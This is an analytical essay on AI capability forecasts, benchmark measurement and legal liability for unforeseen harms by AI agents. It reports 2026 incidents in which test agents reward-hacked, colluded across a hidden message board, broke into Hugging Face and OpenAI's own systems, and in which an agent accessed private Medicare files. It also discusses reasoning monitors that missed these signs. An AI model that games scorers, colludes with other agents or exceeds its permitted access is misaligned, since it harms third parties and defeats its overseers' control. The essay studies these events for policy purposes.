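Open problems are a better test than benchmarks of whether AI can do what people cannot, because somebody already knows the answers to benchmark problems. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI to accept a Lean proof, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. The report is second-hand, and a human took part. Still, if the proof holds, it's hard to deny that AI has contributed something beyond what the best mathematicians had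 managed alone.

The hospital case requires skill at finding software flaws, and most of the evidence on this skill comes from developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's decision to place a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. This closely matches the agent in the hospital case. A company has mixed motives when deciding whether to apply the label, because it brings restrictions but also advertises the product.

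In early December 2026, three American government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Together with eight technology companies, they urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. When Zvi wrote about this in *AI #197*, the circumstances were still unclear, including how much AI was involved. He warned readers against relying on any list of things AI will be able to do, since some of its new abilities will be ones nobody had considered.

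### Superhuman ability in nearly all fields

The same models are much less impressive elsewhere. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field. GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

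AI models do better at work that a computer can check than at work that needs judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to tests of judgement and was not surprised by the results.

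The likely reason is that training can provide millions of corrections for mathematics and coding but very few for choosing research directions. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but researchers may need years to find out whether they chose a good direction.

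Even OpenAI's Noam Brown allows for this unevenness when he claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers it very intelligent and very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This combination raises the risk of uncontemplated harm, because the system's skill lets it find methods that nobody foresaw and its poor judgement makes it more likely to choose a harmful one.

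ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing general ability. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published that score in September 2026 alongside a score of 62.7% for the same model. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and the 99.9% came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

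People can solve all of these environments, so even a perfect score would not prove superhuman ability. The gap between the two scores matters more for liability, because the business that deploys a model often builds the harness. A developer may test a model, conclude that it cannot do something dangerous, and sell it to a customer whose harness lets the model do it.

### Working without supervision

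METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human time, so an agent with a horizon of eight hours may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

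To obtain the number, METR first times people with relevant expertise on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then has each model attempt each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. By 2026 H was doubling about every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a newer estimate from The Information of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. It also cites The Information for a horizon of about one work week for the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

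These numbers are becoming unreliable for the strongest models, because estimating H requires tasks both shorter and longer than H. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, METR has to extend the curve to task lengths for which it has few or no results, and small choices can then change the estimate a lot. METR (2026) reported in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. It also suspected that errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting those errors might lower these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

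METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended ones in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks create a new problem because hiring experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, and METR has to estimate how long some of them take humans.

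ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. METR had averaged the times of successful human attempts and treated the result as exact. Counting the failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changes by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons move together and their rate of growth stays the same. This would not hold if METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The evidence for the trend is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI can now do a week's work.

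Software benchmarks also differ from ordinary work, where instructions are vague and tools break. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how agents perform on their own researchers' tasks. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a specialist who knows the material may be up to ten times faster.

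How fast OpenAI's agents seem to be improving also depends heavily on the success rate one chooses, so one person can see rapid growth where another sees very little. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents went from 23% to 46% success on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the type of curve METR uses to those figures, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time more than doubled, from roughly 50 minutes to 130. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from roughly 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two data points per month, and staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved.

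Unsupervised work needs a higher standard than 80%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that METR's results fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then p(t) = 2^(−t/H), where H is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If H is a 40-hour work week, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. A business that can tolerate one failure in a hundred would then have to check the agent's work about every half hour.

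An AI agent that usually fails may have little commercial use but can still do a lot of harm. If an agent can break into a hospital in one attempt out of twenty, a developer that runs a thousand copies, each trying once, should expect about fifty break-ins.

### AI that improves AI

Developers now report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Zvi, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a first among its publicly released models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that rating means the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

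On 5 November, METR released an outside assessment of Anthropic after eleven weeks inside the company with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. Anthropic combines its test results into an index, and METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so on this estimate AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

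Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but its reasons are not public. The index covers mainly tasks with checkable answers, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR's multiple of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, because it thought that the answers took little effort and that faster individuals do not make a whole company equally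 faster.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% more than Epoch's own figure of 14 since late 2024, far less than a doubling. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They believed they were still better than the models at choosing ideas worth pursuing, though one doubted that this would last.

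Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress may not keep accelerating. Suppose AI did all the research, and an AI twice as good did twice as much in the same time. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubled the quality of the software, each doubling of quality would come sooner than the last. If it less than doubled the quality, each doubling would take longer, even with no humans slowing the work. Nobody has measured this well at the frontier, and research also needs chips for experiments, which software cannot produce. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

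### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by late 2027. Its members then moved to later dates, but METR's assessment led them to return to earlier ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

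They reach these dates in several ways. One method extends in a straight line the recent trend in "research taste" (the ability to choose worthwhile experiments) and gives July or September 2027. Another extends staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027.

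In August, the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as METR's estimate implies. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is also a sign that the model was wrong about something, and the authors admit they do not know what. Several other people revised their forecasts in response to the same assessment. Their recent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on one document that the public can read only in part.

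Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also notes that people's dates can refer to when AI reaches a certain capability, when it visibly affects the world, or when human decisions no longer matter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, warns of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which is a claim about control and much stronger than a claim about capability.

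Surveys of researchers have produced much later dates. In 2023, long before the results above, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their forecasts are out of date, but the gap between the last two rows of this table is still instructive.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI researchers alone preferable to the best human researchers without AI | 50% before 2029 |
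| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | AI researchers alone preferable, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
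| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' forecasts for these two milestones were 69 years apart. A gap that large must come from how the question was framed, and it should make legislators wary of any single date from a survey.

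### Why sceptics expect it to take longer

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. A model produces its answer one piece at a time, and if each piece has a probability e of going wrong beyond repair, an answer of n pieces is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time and an answer of 10,000 pieces almost never. Models now complete tasks that need far more pieces than that, largely because they can detect and repair mistakes. LeCun's other argument has held up better. Text contains little of what a child learns by watching and handling objects, and he thinks a machine needs an internal model of the physical world in order to plan in it. An AI without such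 a model could still surpass people at mathematics or hacking.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and break down outside it. The unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3 were supposed to expose that weakness, so GPT-6 Astra's scores on it count against the strong form of his view. The fall to 62.7% with a standard harness and the useless test designs that METR's staff received are roughly what a milder form would predict.

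Ord's doubts about the pace concern cost. Developers could multiply the computing power for reinforcement learning many times over while it was a small part of their budgets. They cannot do so once it is a large part, and each further gain takes a very large increase. Agents are already expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. A company may pay that if the agents are worth it, but it cannot increase its spending tenfold every year for long.

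Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, pointing out that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, whereas no scale of AI capability has this property. Scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If he is right, a rise of 29 points a year instead of 15 doesn't show that Anthropic's real progress has doubled, since the later points may represent more or less progress than the earlier ones. Forecasts that extend such an index in a straight line have the same weakness. Sceptics can't use the scores to show that progress is slow, either.

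### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute about how capable AI is now concerns how to measure it. Naam accepts that METR's chart may be accurate for its own tasks, and METR's staff agree that checkable tasks are easier for AI than messy ones. The same model could handle week-long tasks when measured at 50% success on well-specified software work, but only quarter-hour tasks when measured at 80% success on a researcher's real work.

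The dispute about the next five years is mostly factual, and it has two main parts. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI in 2027 believe that AI's judgement will improve soon after its checkable skills do, and that AI research will keep speeding itself up. Sceptics doubt at least one of these. Evidence will accumulate on both. METR can repeat its judgement tasks on newer models to test the first, and OpenAI can report whether its researchers still credit people with the key ideas, which bears on the second. Legislators currently have no good basis for either assuming or ruling out that general superhuman AI will arrive before 2032.

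Kovač's concern about harms nobody imagined applies whichever forecast is right, because superhuman skill in a single field is enough to raise it, and AI already has such skill in some fields. The forecasts matter more for how large the worst unforeseen harm could be, and therefore for whether any company could pay for it.

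## Unplanned harms by AI agents in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computers that nobody had told them to attack, much as the imaginary agent broke into the hospital's. With actual events, it is possible to check what the developer knew and when, so four questions apply to each case:

- Was the kind of harm known?
- Was the route to it known?
- Had anyone warned of it in print beforehand?
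- Could money make good the loss?

Kovač's strongest case, a harm of a kind nobody had conceived of, would need a "no" to the first question.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible.

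OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

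According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and a range of credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. A few agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, copied private test data into a public dataset. One agent had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Other agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

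Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alarms went off. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they had first got in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how this happened, according to OpenAI's own presentation of the events. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

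The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators used this reasoning to work out the purpose of the attack. According to the summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents had a general way to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

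Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical report, described something similar. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

These conclusions about motive have serious limitations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI confined the outside investigators to a short period in July. They could not run the internal model. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account of the agents' reasoning too charitable.

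### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The kind of harm was known. A company that tests its models for skill at breaking into computers has obviously thought about break-ins.

Whether the route was known depends, again, on how specifically one describes it. The agents used several software flaws that nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face knew of. At the most general level, though, the behaviour was reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI had known about reward hacking for ten years, and illustrates it with an early example, a program in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

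The description that matters most here, of agents leaving their test environments and working together, falls between those two. OpenAI's timeline puts the first message from one agent to others on 12 May, during training, and the first unintended internet access on 26 May. One of its teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July, after agents overloaded and crashed an internal service, the security staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

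One team at OpenAI had seen the pieces of this route, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not connected them. American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their duties as known to the company, which would count against OpenAI if it claimed not to have contemplated the route. For deterrence, it matters more why OpenAI missed the danger in early July. It needed a rule about who must be told of such observations, not a new scientific idea, and it has since promised clearer rules.

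METR had also published warnings. By then it had collected 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) discussed those cases in May, seven weeks before the intrusion.

The scale of the cooperation was arguably the most surprising part. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on shared tasks, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work separately. But lawyers and researchers had already foreseen the general problem. Karnow's air-traffic example dates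 from 1996, and in 2025 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, listed collusion between AI agents among the main dangers.

A precaution could have worked without anyone predicting the incident. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This slightly overstates how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

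Money could probably compensate for the loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. This was an opening demand, not a measure of the damage, but a company of OpenAI's size can pay that much. Delangue did not go to court, saying his company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. His decision is a reason to doubt that liability will work even when the victim is a well-known business, the defendant is solvent and the facts are public.

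### The lawsuit

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead, arguing in a complaint filed in San Francisco that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST also invokes a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

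That second law removes only one excuse. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and a plaintiff still has to address whether anyone at OpenAI acted "knowingly".

LASST also has to show that it may sue, since it was not the one attacked. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's has some chance. The group wants a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems and make the company change how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There seems to have been no ruling by December 2026, and the suit will not settle whether OpenAI would owe Hugging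 Face damages.

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access, breaching three organisations. Since this has happened at two companies, it is hard to blame the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents on one badly run test.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent visited three Australian government websites while collecting public health data. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent gathered publicly available information but also got into private files with general data about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

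Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, based on government papers released on 23 November. OpenAI knew about the access by 12 August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before that email, but no one formally told the government about the access then. Officials have found no sign that the agent opened patient records.

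Again the kind of harm was familiar, since governments have always protected their computer files from intruders. How it came about was less familiar, because nobody had told this agent to attack anything, and someone who asks for public health statistics does not expect the request to lead to an intrusion. But in May, several weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen agents in training exceed their permitted access, so this was at most a known problem in a new setting.

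The Australian government had also published a warning. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, which was online before the June access, told government bodies that frontier AI makes known vulnerabilities and outdated systems more dangerous. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* interprets the advisory as saying that AI worsens existing weaknesses rather than creating a wholly new category of risk. Three days after the agent got in, ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), which urged leaders to strengthen basic security because AI was speeding up attacks. The government did not learn of the Medicare access until eleven weeks after this statement. These warnings gave a government agency good reason to fix its portal, but they were much less useful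 for predicting what an OpenAI agent would do on an innocent task.

There was little harm to compensate, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable but its direct effects minor. The delay is more worrying for anyone who relies on tort law. The government did not know for almost three months that it had a claim, although OpenAI knew about the incident for at least four weeks of that time. Hugging Face, by contrast, caught its intruders itself. A developer need not fear damages for a harm that its victims never discover or never trace back to it.

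HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has tested the first claim, but it could be right. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. If neither the agent's user nor its developer had that intention, there may be nobody to charge for an act that would be a crime if a human hacker did it.

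A rapid review by Australian government agencies recommended ways to deal with this, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Because the offence would depend on the company's precautions, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone planned the intrusion. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

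### Ordinary wrongs or near misses

People draw two different lessons from these events. The first is that they are ordinary wrongs committed in a new way. Breaking into a computer is already a legal wrong, whoever or whatever does it, and Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, argues that the law should still apply when an AI system performs the act. The Australian episode shows that some statutes need amending, particularly those that depend on a person's intention. But legislatures routinely amend statutes when technology changes, and they do not need a theory of unimaginable harms to do so.

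On the second view, the harm that could have occurred matters more than the harm that did. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major one that "might be the last one we get". Albanese reasoned the same way when he said that an incident with minor effects could have more serious ones elsewhere. The agents had administrator-level access to several server clusters at Hugging Face, whose models other businesses download and run. They used that access to look for clues about a test, but with another goal, the argument goes, they could have done far more damage.

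These views are compatible, since one is about the kind of harm and the other about its possible size. The second is harder to support because it depends on events that did not happen. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the agents' conduct is mixed evidence. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another raised a similar objection to running code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Most of the agents that reached the board during the attack recognised that it was out of bounds and joined anyway.

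Narrow goals do not fully explain why the damage stayed small. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they were trying to pass a test, which is itself a narrow goal. Agents can also cause damage that is not part of any goal, as in early July, when these agents' sheer level of activity crashed an OpenAI service they were using. Most of the attack ended because, by the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including every coordinator the investigators identified, and the break-in had produced little of use for fooling the scorer. OpenAI had not designed any of this to contain an attack, so the near-miss reading seems right in that the outcome depended a good deal on luck. How much worse it could have been is still a guess, which matters for any proposal to scale damages to what nearly happened.

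Neither reading gives Kovač an example of a wholly new kind of harm. Every case here is unauthorised access to computers, with some copying of data, and people have done both for decades. The only surprises were who did it, how, and how many took part. These incidents don't show that wholly new kinds of harm are rare, because they came to light when someone recognised an intrusion, and nobody is monitoring for a harm that fits no existing category. Better investigations would at least help with the question of size. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and to give outside experts enough access to run the models involved. Those experts could then test whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have gone further.

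## Whether the law should act before superhuman AI exists

Members of Congress proposed several bills after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Kovač had argued in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* that lawmakers should not wait for such incidents. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) makes a similar argument about rare catastrophes and uses COVID-19 to illustrate the harm of overlooking them.

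Proposals for early action vary widely in severity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. A draft House bill of 7 October, described in Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026), would only make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. An argument could easily justify the House draft but fall far short of justifying the ban.

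### The argument for acting now

The argument has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that AI will outperform the best people in nearly all fields within the time it takes to make law.
2. Some of the harm it could then do would be impossible to undo or to compensate.
3. Liability deters harm through what developers expect when they design a system, so the rules must be clear by then.
4. Legislatures can write rules that take effect only when a dangerous capability appears, so acting early costs little if it never does.

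The first three premises are meant to show that waiting is dangerous, and the fourth that acting has few drawbacks. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth may still prefer to wait.

### How much time there is

Current forecasts give no good reason to rule out general superhuman AI before 2032, and legislation can take years, as the EU's product liability directive took four. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known objection to acting early in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI may improve quickly in the laboratory but argue that its effects on the world will not come quickly.

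Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects spread over decades. A new method has to become a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Factories had access to electric power for almost 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

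They think that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that legislators can therefore regulate problems as they emerge in one sector after another. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. They focus instead on power over the world, and expect people who use AI to keep most of it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least cautious users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of evidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noting that surveys of doctors' AI use include tasks like transcribing dictated notes, and that the share asking a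 chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to about 12% in a year.

That exchange is about ordinary users, but the AI Futures Project is mainly worried about AI companies, which can immediately use their newest models in their own research. The Hugging Face attack supports this concern, since OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Adopting AI slowly will not protect hospitals from an agent that escapes from a developer's computers.

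Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted this. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the same should be true of an argument about an agent that attacks on its own. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow effects on employment, but not to expect years of warning before an accident.

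They also admit in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself without much human help. They do not expect such self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better software cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress. That speedup falls well short of such self-improvement, but it is a reason to take their caveat seriously.

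### Harms that cannot be undone

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, much as a house buyer pays a deposit to keep a house available while she has it surveyed. For AI, this might mean paying to make sure that somebody can switch a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain that ability, according to WLRN. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability, because it cannot recall the copies.

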